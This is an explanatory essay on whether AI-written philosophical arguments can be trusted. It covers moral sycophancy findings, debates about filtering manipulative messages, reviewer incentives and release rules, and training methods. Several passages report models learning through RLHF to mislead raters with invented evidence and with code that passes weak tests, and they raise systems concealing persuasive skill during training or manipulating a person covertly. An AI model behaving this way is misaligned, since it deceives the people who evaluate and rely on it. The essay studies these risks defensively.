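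The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs decided many of the debates. But one side of a dilemma may have the better case, and a good judge would then choose it every time. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether a judge who keeps choosing the same side is relying on prior beliefs or recognizing the better case.

Researchers can at least check whether a judge is consistent. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, a study led by Google DeepMind, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 moral dilemmas. A simulated user described a dilemma to one of four leading models, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. The team then varied details that shouldn't affect the answer.

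Small talk about the weather didn't change the models' advice, and relevant new facts usually did, as they should. But reversing the order of the two reasons changed the judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages instead of one changed it in 10% to 24%. When the user said which action they favored, three of the four models moved toward it by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

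The models often changed their reasons as well as their advice, producing justifications for whatever the user preferred. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". A reviewer could easily miss it, because each justification looks sensible on its own.

The organizer can run an AI critic on the ten pages a hundred times, with the considerations in different orders and no hint of what the panel thinks, and set aside any verdict that keeps changing. A critic that reverses its verdict when only the order changes has been wrong at least once. Consistency doesn't prove sound judgment, though, because a model could give the same wrong answer every time. Earlier experiments found that the order of cases also affects professional philosophers' judgments, but nobody can test philosophers this way because they would remember their previous attempts.

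### Critics who mean what they say

Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared these role-players with people who really disagreed, and found that sincere dissent stimulated more and better thinking in the group. One plausible reason is that people find it easy to ignore a colleague who will agree with them again after the meeting.

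AI critics seem well suited to playing devil's advocate. In *Sophistry on steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna compares AI persuaders to sophists, who would argue cleverly for anyone who paid them. An AI system has no "skin in the game" because it isn't committed to the claims it defends. McKenna adds that this can be an advantage, since people with something at stake sometimes lie to protect it.

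But a similar difference between sincere and assigned dissent may exist in AI systems. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked each of four models about dilemmas several times in different words, then kept only the questions it answered consistently. All four models won more debates when they argued for the side they had favored. Yet when another AI compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. An organizer who picked critics by the quality of their writing might therefore choose the less convincing ones. The study used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

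A model's preference may also depend on its audience. When the researchers told a model about a judge whose values conflicted with its earlier answers, it often chose to defend the judge's side. So the organizer should find out which side each AI system favors before telling it about the panel, and then have it argue for that side.

The best human critics of the ten pages are probably philosophers who already reject the conclusion for different reasons. They may also be the most reluctant to admit that the argument is good. Paying them for flaws that a neutral group confirms, rather than for recommending rejection, would reduce that problem.

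### Can a filter tell manipulation from good philosophy?

AI could also review everything a person reads, including ordinary messages. Christiano imagined automated systems that would check each message first and describe the sender's intended effect to the recipient. In an online exchange, Dai asked how this could stop a patient attacker. Suppose someone tells their AI to talk to Christiano in their name, without getting caught and for years if necessary, until he adopts a certain moral theory and spreads it to friends. It is unclear what a filter could detect in any one of those messages that wouldn't also be present in a normal conversation about morality.

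Christiano answered that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as making one. In the clearest case, the attacker writes many messages, predicts the effect of each, and sends the one most likely to work. A defender with an equally good AI can predict the effect of the message that arrives, then block it or explain the error it could cause. Christiano also thought filtering was a minor part of the defense, along with measures such as legal liability and keeping track of who is good to talk to.

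Christiano then gave a simple model with three quantities:

- X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment they actually reach.
- X″ is their AI's best guess about X, after it has seen X′. The AI acts on X″.

Suppose X is how confident the panel should ideally be that digital minds count equally, and X′ is how confident it actually is. If an attacker's message raises X′ by 30 points whatever the truth is, an AI that knows this will treat an X′ of 80 as 50, so the attacker gains nothing. More generally, if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predictably push X″, the AI's corrected estimate, in any direction, because the AI could predict the same push and would already have corrected for it.

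The AI also learns less from X′ after such a message. If the message takes every reader to 90, an X′ of 90 contains no information about X, so the AI has to rely on what it believed before. The informed panel in the earlier worked example did the same when it stayed at 30% after reading an argument that convinces everyone.

Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation. An AI that defers to its user does more than treat the user's opinion as evidence. Attackers may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

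Dai had first guessed that a filter would model what an honest person might say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in unusual ways. If Dai reached a surprising moral view and wanted to discuss it with Christiano, Dai's own AI might warn that Christiano's filter would flag Dai as suspicious and could block future messages. Moral progress would then depend more on which views filters flag as unusual than on what people think. Early mistakes in the filters could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a better filter might look like an attacker. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its likely effects, without trying to determine whether the sender was compromised.

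Dai mainly objected that the attack might look like an ordinary philosophical conversation but be optimized to lead to a particular conclusion. It might contain an error that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect, unless somebody had worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions.

Christiano realized they had been imagining different situations. He had been thinking of people who went about their ordinary business and could put off hard moral questions until a dangerous period of rapid change was over. In the meantime, their AIs wouldn't treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. But he worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and tell their AIs not to protect them.

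For people who do want to deliberate together, Christiano suggested that a defender could learn from a pattern of messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural remarks move a listener's confidence up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An attacker's AI drafts ten natural remarks each time and sends the one that raises confidence the most, which adds about 7.7 points on average. One such remark doesn't prove that the remarks were selected, but four in a row add about 31 points, and a rise that large would happen by chance only about once in a thousand conversations.

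But confidence also rises steadily when someone has a good argument and explains it well. Christiano acknowledged the concern that the defender can't tell whether the steady rise comes from good reasons or from the attacker's selection of drafts, because only the attacker saw the discarded ones. He thought this could happen only if the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew and the defender didn't.

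Christiano is probably right that equally capable AIs can predict persuasion equally well, but a filter's prediction that the ten pages will convince most readers doesn't show whether the pages are correct. Discounting X′ by the right amount requires knowing how often arguments like this one convince people when their conclusions are false, and nobody knows that for philosophy. The model describes what a good filter would do, but for the reason Dai gives, nobody can yet build one for philosophical arguments.

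Still, Dai asks for more than a useful filter needs. A reviewer doesn't need a complete theory of good reasoning to notice that "equal weight" changed meaning between page two and page nine. Filters could catch many errors of that kind but would miss errors that nobody knows how to recognize. Such filters would be worth having, provided that nobody assumes a message is safe because it got through.

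The panel can also take away the attacker's private information. It could ask the developer for every draft of the argument, or have the system write ten versions and choose one at random. To keep a filter from stopping moral progress, its designers could have it attach warnings to messages instead of blocking them. They could also send a random sample of flagged messages to human reviewers, who would look for good arguments that the filter misjudged.

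### What does approval prove?

Readers will naturally check an argument less carefully once reviewers have approved it. In the July discussion on Daily Nous, Schwitzgebel called a journal's approval "evidence about evidence" because it shows that several experts, applying unusually demanding standards, thought the reasoning was worth taking seriously. Schwitzgebel used this idea to explain why journals should reject AI-written papers, but the commenter Dale E. Miller used the same idea to argue that publication in a journal as selective as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it.

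Another commenter replied that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the reviewers have. Readers of AI-generated philosophy have to rely more on reviewers' approval, because they don't have a human author's judgment in addition to the journal's.

A recent case suggests that review can't always find the flaws before release. Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, describes a commentary on drug-enhanced sport that the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in August 2025. In March 2026, a critic in the journal *Bioethics* alleged that the commentary contained invented citations and real ones that didn't support its claims, and saw these as signs of AI use. The editor of *Bioethics* wrote that an automated reference check there would have stopped the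 paper before any reviewer saw it.

If the allegation is right, reviewers and editors missed errors that anyone could have found by looking up the references. They might still catch a bad premise, because reviewers mainly judge the reasoning, and many don't check citations at all. But a bad premise about consciousness is much harder to find than a nonexistent article, and no automated check will find it.

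Several approvals are stronger evidence when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of sound arguments and 50% of flawed ones, and the panel is initially 30% confident that an argument is sound. One approval should raise that to about 44%. Three approvals should raise it to 71% if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but only to 44% if they all make the same mistakes. Three philosophers who use the same AI model to write their reports may be closer to the second case. One referee on Daily Nous already felt they should be using AI to write reports more efficiently.

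Repeated attempts make approval even weaker evidence that an argument is sound. If a flawed argument has a 20% chance of getting past the reviewers, an AI system that submits ten different versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one through, provided each version gets a fresh review. Human authors also resubmit rejected papers, but rarely ten times in a week. Reviewers should count all versions of an argument as one submission and tell readers how many versions there were.

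Opposing reviewers should also publish what they tried, because the panel learns very little from the word "approved". If they reported, for example, that six critics spent 200 hours on the argument, raised 40 objections and still think two of them are serious, the panel would know where to look first, and a later panel would have somewhere to start.

### Who decides what gets released?

Reviewers who can stop bad arguments can also stop good ones, which gives power to whoever chooses the reviewers. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna worries more about the quantity of arguments than their quality. A healthy "marketplace of arguments" offers people a roughly representative sample of the good arguments on each side. Writing and spreading arguments used to take so much work that no one could easily flood the market. That limit is gone mainly for those with the money and technology to build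 and run AI systems that produce arguments.

Review could make this worse if the company whose model wrote the ten pages also supplies the AI critics, because it would then control both the argument and the objections to it. Independent reviewers wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as McKenna notes, people disagree about what a representative sample would be. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths will think the best arguments favor that view, and a skeptic will think the opposite.

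Some limits on the reviewers' power would help. They should have to give reasons for holding an argument back, let its supporters appeal to a different group, and release it after a fixed time unless that group agrees to extend the delay. Supporters should also be able to choose some of the reviewers, as opponents can.

The reverse danger is that one party mistakenly releases what everyone else withheld. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten AI companies each discover the same harmful argument and decide independently whether to release it, each with a 95% chance of withholding it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 equally careful companies, it is about 92%.

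Giving every company a veto would create the opposite problem. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good argument, ten companies would together block about 40% of such arguments. A majority vote would make both mistakes very rare if the companies judged independently. They probably wouldn't, since they train similar models on similar text, but a vote would still be safer than letting the most eager or most cautious company decide for everyone.

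A vote to withhold an argument binds only those who agree to it. Others may get much the same argument from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The person most likely to publish the argument is someone it has convinced, who may feel a moral duty to share it. Reviewers who withhold an argument should therefore have their best objections ready to publish the day it leaks.

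## Can AI be trained to do philosophy well without being trained to persuade?

Critics, first readers and unexposed groups all deal with an argument after an AI system has written it. The developer can act earlier by changing what the system learns to write. An obvious way to teach it philosophy is to have it write many arguments and reward it for the ones philosophers judge to be good. But philosophers can pick only the arguments that seem good to them, so the system learns to write both sound arguments and merely appealing ones.

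### Picking the best of a hundred arguments

Suppose a system drafts 100 arguments about digital minds, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Each score is the argument's quality plus its appeal. Quality and appeal each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so a sound draft is no more likely than a bad one to be appealing. Both are measured in units of quality's standard deviation, and a is the standard deviation of appeal.

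The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + a²), and quality and appeal contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to their variances, 1 and a². So on average

rise in quality = 2.51 / √(1 + a²)

rise in appeal = 2.51 × a² / √(1 + a²)

| How much appeal varies, compared with quality | Rise in quality | Rise in appeal |
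|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half as much | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Equally | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Twice as much | 1.1 | 4.5 |

Quality rises in every row, so letting a judge choose is better than picking a draft at random. But when appeal varies twice as much as quality, four fifths of the winner's lead comes from appeal. Writing more drafts doesn't change that share. The winner among 10,000 drafts would gain 1.7 units of quality and 6.9 of appeal.

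Readers could allow for this if they knew how much appeal varied. Suppose the panel's members have learned from human authors that quality and appeal vary equally, so they attribute half of an argument's apparent strength to quality. In the bottom row, the winner seems 5.6 units better than average, so the members will rate its quality 2.8 units above average, when it is really 1.1 units above.

Extreme outliers in appeal make the result worse. Suppose quality and appeal vary equally, except that one draft in 100 contains a trick worth 20 extra units of appeal, whatever the draft's quality. About 63% of batches include at least one such draft, and one of them wins. If there is only one, the judge's choice is no better than a random pick. The average rise in quality across all batches falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. If larger batches keep turning up a trick far stronger than all the others, the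 rise in quality shrinks toward zero as batches grow.

Nobody knows whether philosophical arguments have outliers like these, though Dai's comparison of moral arguments with adversarial examples suggests they might. Quality and appeal may not be independent either. Clear writing probably improves both, but admitting doubts may improve an argument while making it less appealing. In that case, the judge would tend to choose drafts that leave doubts out.

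### Training for persuasion on purpose

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the debating experiments, had already tried something close to this example. For the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The team used 56,283 of the conversations to train a separate model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, the AI drafted at least 12 replies each time and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind the most.

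With open-weight models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. One small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which would leave less to select from.

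Other changes reduced accuracy far more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in its training. Telling models to use facts and evidence in their arguments made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as they could. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

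The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As in the debating experiments, people seem to respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. A system that learns to convince philosophers might similarly offer many considerations, including some that don't support its conclusion.

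Persuasion and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions, though. The team also trained open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were, but the share of their claims that were accurate rose by almost five percentage points.

### Learning to mislead by accident

Most developers don't set out to train models to persuade. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this method also teaches a model to mislead its raters.

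In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training on public ratings of chatbots, the model was barely more accurate, but evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often and accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. The model had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively, and to write consistent arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect.

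In the other task, programming, the student evaluators usually tried each program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The model's programs became harder to read, and some were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote. Similarly, if philosophers always check an argument for validity and the best-known objections, training on their ratings could produce arguments with flaws that those checks miss.

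Safeguards against deliberate deception may miss this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting this problem.

These models were small and are now very old, and three minutes is much less than the panel's week. More time would help the panel find flaws it knows how to look for. But the models may have become so much more appealing because they couldn't get much better at the task itself, and an AI that has reached the limit of its philosophical ability would be in the same position. Training would keep raising its scores, almost entirely by making its work more appealing.

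### Penalizing convincing falsehoods

One proposal from 2026 would keep human feedback but reverse it when the humans are provably wrong. A system would argue for answers to questions that have verifiable answers, such as hard probability puzzles, in front of judges who couldn't see the correct answers. The developer would reward the system for convincing the judges of a true answer and penalize it for convincing them of a false one.

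Suppose a convincing argument earns 1 point if its conclusion is true and loses 3 if it is false, while an unconvincing argument earns nothing. If the system's confidence in an answer is p, it can expect p − 3(1 − p) points for convincing the judges. This is positive only if p is above 75%, so the system should learn to be convincing only when it is fairly sure. In the earlier worked example, an honest system convinced the panel of 80% of true views and 20% of false ones. The aim of this kind of training is to lower the 20% without lowering the 80%.

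The system might learn to recognize which questions have an answer key. It could then argue carefully about probability but remain as persuasive as ever about digital minds. Developers could partly test for this by training it on mathematics and logic, then checking whether it still convinces people of more true answers than false ones in history or law. A good result would be encouraging, but nobody can run the same check on moral philosophy, because it has no answer key.

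The penalty also depends on the conclusion, so a bad argument for a true answer still earns a point. Where people can check individual steps, the developer should penalize bad ones too.

A more serious worry is that a system has to learn which falsehoods would convince people in order to avoid convincing them of those falsehoods. Someone who stole the training records could reverse the rewards and produce a system that is very good at deceiving people. The system might also keep its persuasive skill and learn only to hide it during training. The method is worth trying with small models and well-guarded records, but it could do more harm than good if a company used it on its strongest system first.

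### Making correct explanations easier to reward

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes anticipated much of this problem in the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who also studies advanced AI. Barnes thought it was much easier to train a system to persuade than to explain things correctly. A company can measure persuasion by asking people what they think after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Checking whether an explanation is correct requires an expert, which takes longer and costs more.

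A commenter pointed out that this difference is probably largest in philosophy. Asking people whether a philosophical argument persuaded them is as easy as in any other field, but there is little agreement on what would make it correct.

Barnes recommended that AI companies:

- avoid training models on simple customer feedback
- ban customers from using their models for persuasion or manipulation
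- work on making correct explanations easier to reward
- measure how truthful their models are, and eventually guarantee it for narrow kinds of question
- let outsiders audit their systems.

The advice about customer feedback is the easiest to apply to philosophy. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update shows the risk of relying on whether users like a model. A company could still ask customers whether an answer was clear or too long, but not use their feedback to judge whether the answer's moral conclusion was right.

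A guarantee of truthfulness would cover only parts of a philosophical argument. An auditor could confirm that the ten pages quote their opponents accurately, cite real experiments and state the evidence on consciousness fairly, but could not confirm that digital minds count equally. If auditors tried to certify that too, they would be certifying their own moral views. Barnes warned of a version of this danger, in which even careful efforts to ensure truthfulness could lock in people's existing biases and assumptions.

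Banning persuasive uses wouldn't help the panel much either, because the panel asked for an argument and the AI's developer may be trying to help. Barnes suspected that the bigger risk might come after people had made AI safe in a narrow sense, if they still weren't "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection.

### Formal proofs

A developer can avoid rewarding AI for appealing to readers by rewarding only what a machine can check. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* recommends using AI for proofs that start from reasonable-looking assumptions and reach a controversial conclusion. In 2000, for example, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory of the value of different populations can meet a short list of conditions that most people would accept. Such a proof shows that people can't keep all of the conditions,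 but not which one to give up.

The panel could use a proof like this. Consider three principles:

1. Beings with the same kinds of experience have equal moral weight.
2. Political power should be proportional to moral weight.
3. Nobody should be able to gain political power by copying themselves.

If software can have human-like experiences and copies vote as the original does, no society can hold that each copy has the same weight as the original, that equal weight brings an equal share of power, and that no one should gain power by copying themselves. The first two principles give each copy as much power as the original, so the original gains power by copying itself. People who follow this argument and accept the first principle know they must either give up the second or allow people to win elections by copying themselves. An appealing essay might have kept them from noticing that choice.

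The mathematics in such proofs is usually simple, and the hard part is finding assumptions that lead to a result people can learn something new from. The essay's three quick attempts with Claude didn't manage this. The most interesting proof showed something already fairly obvious, that people can't avoid Arrhenius's result by being uncertain about morality. The conclusion of another followed from a definition alone, and the last was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

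A commenter noticed that the first proof included an unused assumption, and said that language models were surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general. This may be because their training text contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a lot of bad philosophical reasoning. Newer models would probably do better, especially since OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October.

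An AI can still choose assumptions, and names for them, that appeal to readers. Fewer people might defend principle 3 if it were named "the ban on self-multiplication" than if it were named "one person, one vote". The panel should ask for several proofs in which different assumptions conflict, and rewrite the assumptions in its own words before deciding which to reject.

### Grading by better and better AI philosophers

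Proofs can't settle most of philosophy, so people have to judge it, and they may not be good enough at it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to improve the judging. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. Once some systems are somewhat better than most philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

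This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do that, but admits they might not be able to beyond some level. Graders are supposed to reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, unless it is so wrong that something must have gone badly astray, such as that the Earth is flat. That exception is hard to apply here because one grader might consider "a billion copies outweigh a country" as clearly wrong as a flat Earth, while another might regard that reaction as the prejudice described on page seven.

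If graders on the ladder partly reward what they find appealing, the next generation could also learn their tastes and grade by them. Small errors add up as well. Suppose each generation's sense of quality has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous generation's, and each adds its own independent mistakes. After ten generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' standards is about 0.6, and after twenty it is about 0.36. Some of that change might be progress, but people couldn't tell how much.

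Planted errors would provide a partial check on the grader. At each stage, human philosophers could take arguments that look sound, insert a known mistake into half of them, such as using a word in two different senses, and see whether the grader gives those arguments lower scores. The check is only partial because a grader that finds every planted error may still miss errors that nobody knows how to plant. But a grader that misses planted errors shouldn't be used to train the next generation.

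Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several lines of AI graders and trusting them on questions where they converge. As with human reviewers, agreement counts for more when the graders make different mistakes. If one line started with Kantians and another with utilitarians, and both moved toward an answer that neither group had favored, that would be fairly strong evidence for the answer.

### Choosing methods that work elsewhere

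Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog describes as arguably the most promising, doesn't need anyone to grade philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles, or they might differ in how strongly they prefer a simple theory to one that fits every observation. Developers would then see which AI did best on verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask it the philosophical questions.

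The main advantage of this contest is that it doesn't reward appeal. A forecast is right or wrong however elegantly the AI defends it, so the developer in the selection example would use the top row of the table, at least for the questions in the test.

But the contest can't distinguish methods that differ only on moral questions. Two AIs might reason identically about physics and elections, while one treats alarm at a billion voting copies as evidence against a theory and the other treats it as a bias. They would score the same on every verifiable question but might give the panel opposite advice. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good moral reasoning may need the right starting intuitions, and suggests mixing the views of the AIs with the best methods. Mixing these two AIs' views would only produce a compromise between them.

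A closer test would use questions that were philosophical until people found out how to answer them. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1850, then ask it whether matter is made of atoms, whether living things need a vital force, and whether the geometry of space has to be Euclid's. Good answers would show that the training method had given the model some ability to reason ahead of the evidence. There are few such questions, and none is about what people ought to value. They may also differ from the questions that are still open, since people eventually found a way to check them.

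Even if the plan found an excellent AI reasoner, the panel would still need an explanation it could examine. The developer shouldn't train that AI on how convincing readers find its explanations, because that would reward persuasiveness, which the contest had avoided.

### Limits on presentation

The table also shows that a developer could get better philosophy from human judges by making the drafts differ less in appeal. If the variation in appeal fell from twice the variation in quality to half of it, the same judge and the same 100 drafts would improve quality by 2.2 units instead of 1.1. A developer could try to do this by having a separate system rewrite every draft in the same plain style before the judge sees it. Barnes suggested a similar tool for ordinary readers, a browser extension that would keep the ideas in a text or video but remove the powerful rhetoric.

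Plain style might not protect readers as much as it seems. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes that people lower their guard because AI is fluent, helpful and has no visible stake in being believed. In a human author, those traits take effort or suggest good motives, so they are some evidence of reliability. An AI system has them whether or not it is right. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" and speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable to them. Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. If it is correct, a calm, tidy argument could lower a philosopher's guard more than a florid one, because florid writing looks like an attempt to persuade.

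The persuasion experiments also suggest that rhetorical flourishes may be the wrong thing to restrict. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, telling the AI to appeal to people's moral values, or to have a long, sympathetic conversation about their experiences, persuaded people less than just telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. So a limit on length might reduce persuasion more than a ban on vivid writing would. The system could have two pages for its main argument, and the panel could ask for more detail on any step it doubts.

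Vivid examples also have a legitimate use in philosophy, because many arguments depend on how people judge an imagined case. The panel could keep the example of a digital mind that pleads not to be deleted and require an equally vivid one that supports the opposite conclusion, such as a town whose residents lose every vote to copies of one company's software.

Numbered premises help members say which step of an argument they disagree with. Before seeing the conclusion, each member could privately write down how likely each premise is to be true. If they give three independent premises 80% each, the chance that all three are true is about 51%, which may be much lower than their confidence in the conclusion after reading the essay. But an AI can number its premises and still leave out the one the argument most depends on, so a critic should check whether the conclusion follows from the list.

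An argument should come with the strongest objections to it, written by its opponents. If the AI writes both the objections and the replies, it can choose objections it knows how to answer, and readers may feel they have already dealt with the other side. Opponents should also have the last word on at least one objection, so that members have to judge it for themselves.

Personalization seems to matter less than many people fear. In the same 2025 study, models given a person's opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts about their background were only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. No method of personalization added more than one point. But those models didn't have years of someone's private conversations to draw on, as a personal assistant might. Whatever the size of the effect, a ban on personalization also helps critics, because if everyone reads the same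 text, a flaw that one critic finds is in the version everyone read. The neuroscientist on the panel may want technical details that would confuse the others, but the system can put those in an appendix that everyone can read.

### Do rules on manipulation cover honest mistakes?

Companies and governments already have rules against manipulative AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In it, OpenAI promised not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

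A system that openly argues for a wrong view it considers sound could respect all five values. It isn't lying, it leaves the decision to the panel, and it is doing what the panel asked. Harm minimization would help only if the system suspected its conclusion was wrong. Honesty would help somewhat more if OpenAI took it to include admitting how uncertain philosophical conclusions are. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundation of the other values, could make the problem worse if the panel asks for the most convincing case possible. The panel would do better to ask for the case that would be easiest to refute if it were wrong.

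The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques, which work outside people's awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies when such a technique materially distorts people's behavior, intentionally or not, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

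An honest but mistaken argument would usually fall outside the ban, because a system that presents its reasons openly isn't using a subliminal or deceptive technique. A company that knowingly selected arguments for their power to override readers' judgment would be a harder case. The Act also concerns harm to people, so if an argument wrongly persuaded the panel that deleting conscious software was harmless, the software probably wouldn't count as a victim.

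Rules for large companies also don't cover many of the people who can make an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg's team did it with a small open-weight model, and a user can do it with a paragraph of instructions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers gave models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI the same instruction to argue with facts.

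Extending these laws to sincere error would be a mistake, because officials would then have to decide which philosophical conclusions are false. They could instead regulate how developers produce arguments. They could require a developer that sells AI philosophy to governments to disclose how many drafts its system wrote, who or what chose among them, and whether training rewarded the system for convincing people. The developer could also have to report how often the system convinces readers of true answers and of false answers to verifiable questions. A panel could ask for all of this in its contract without waiting for a law.
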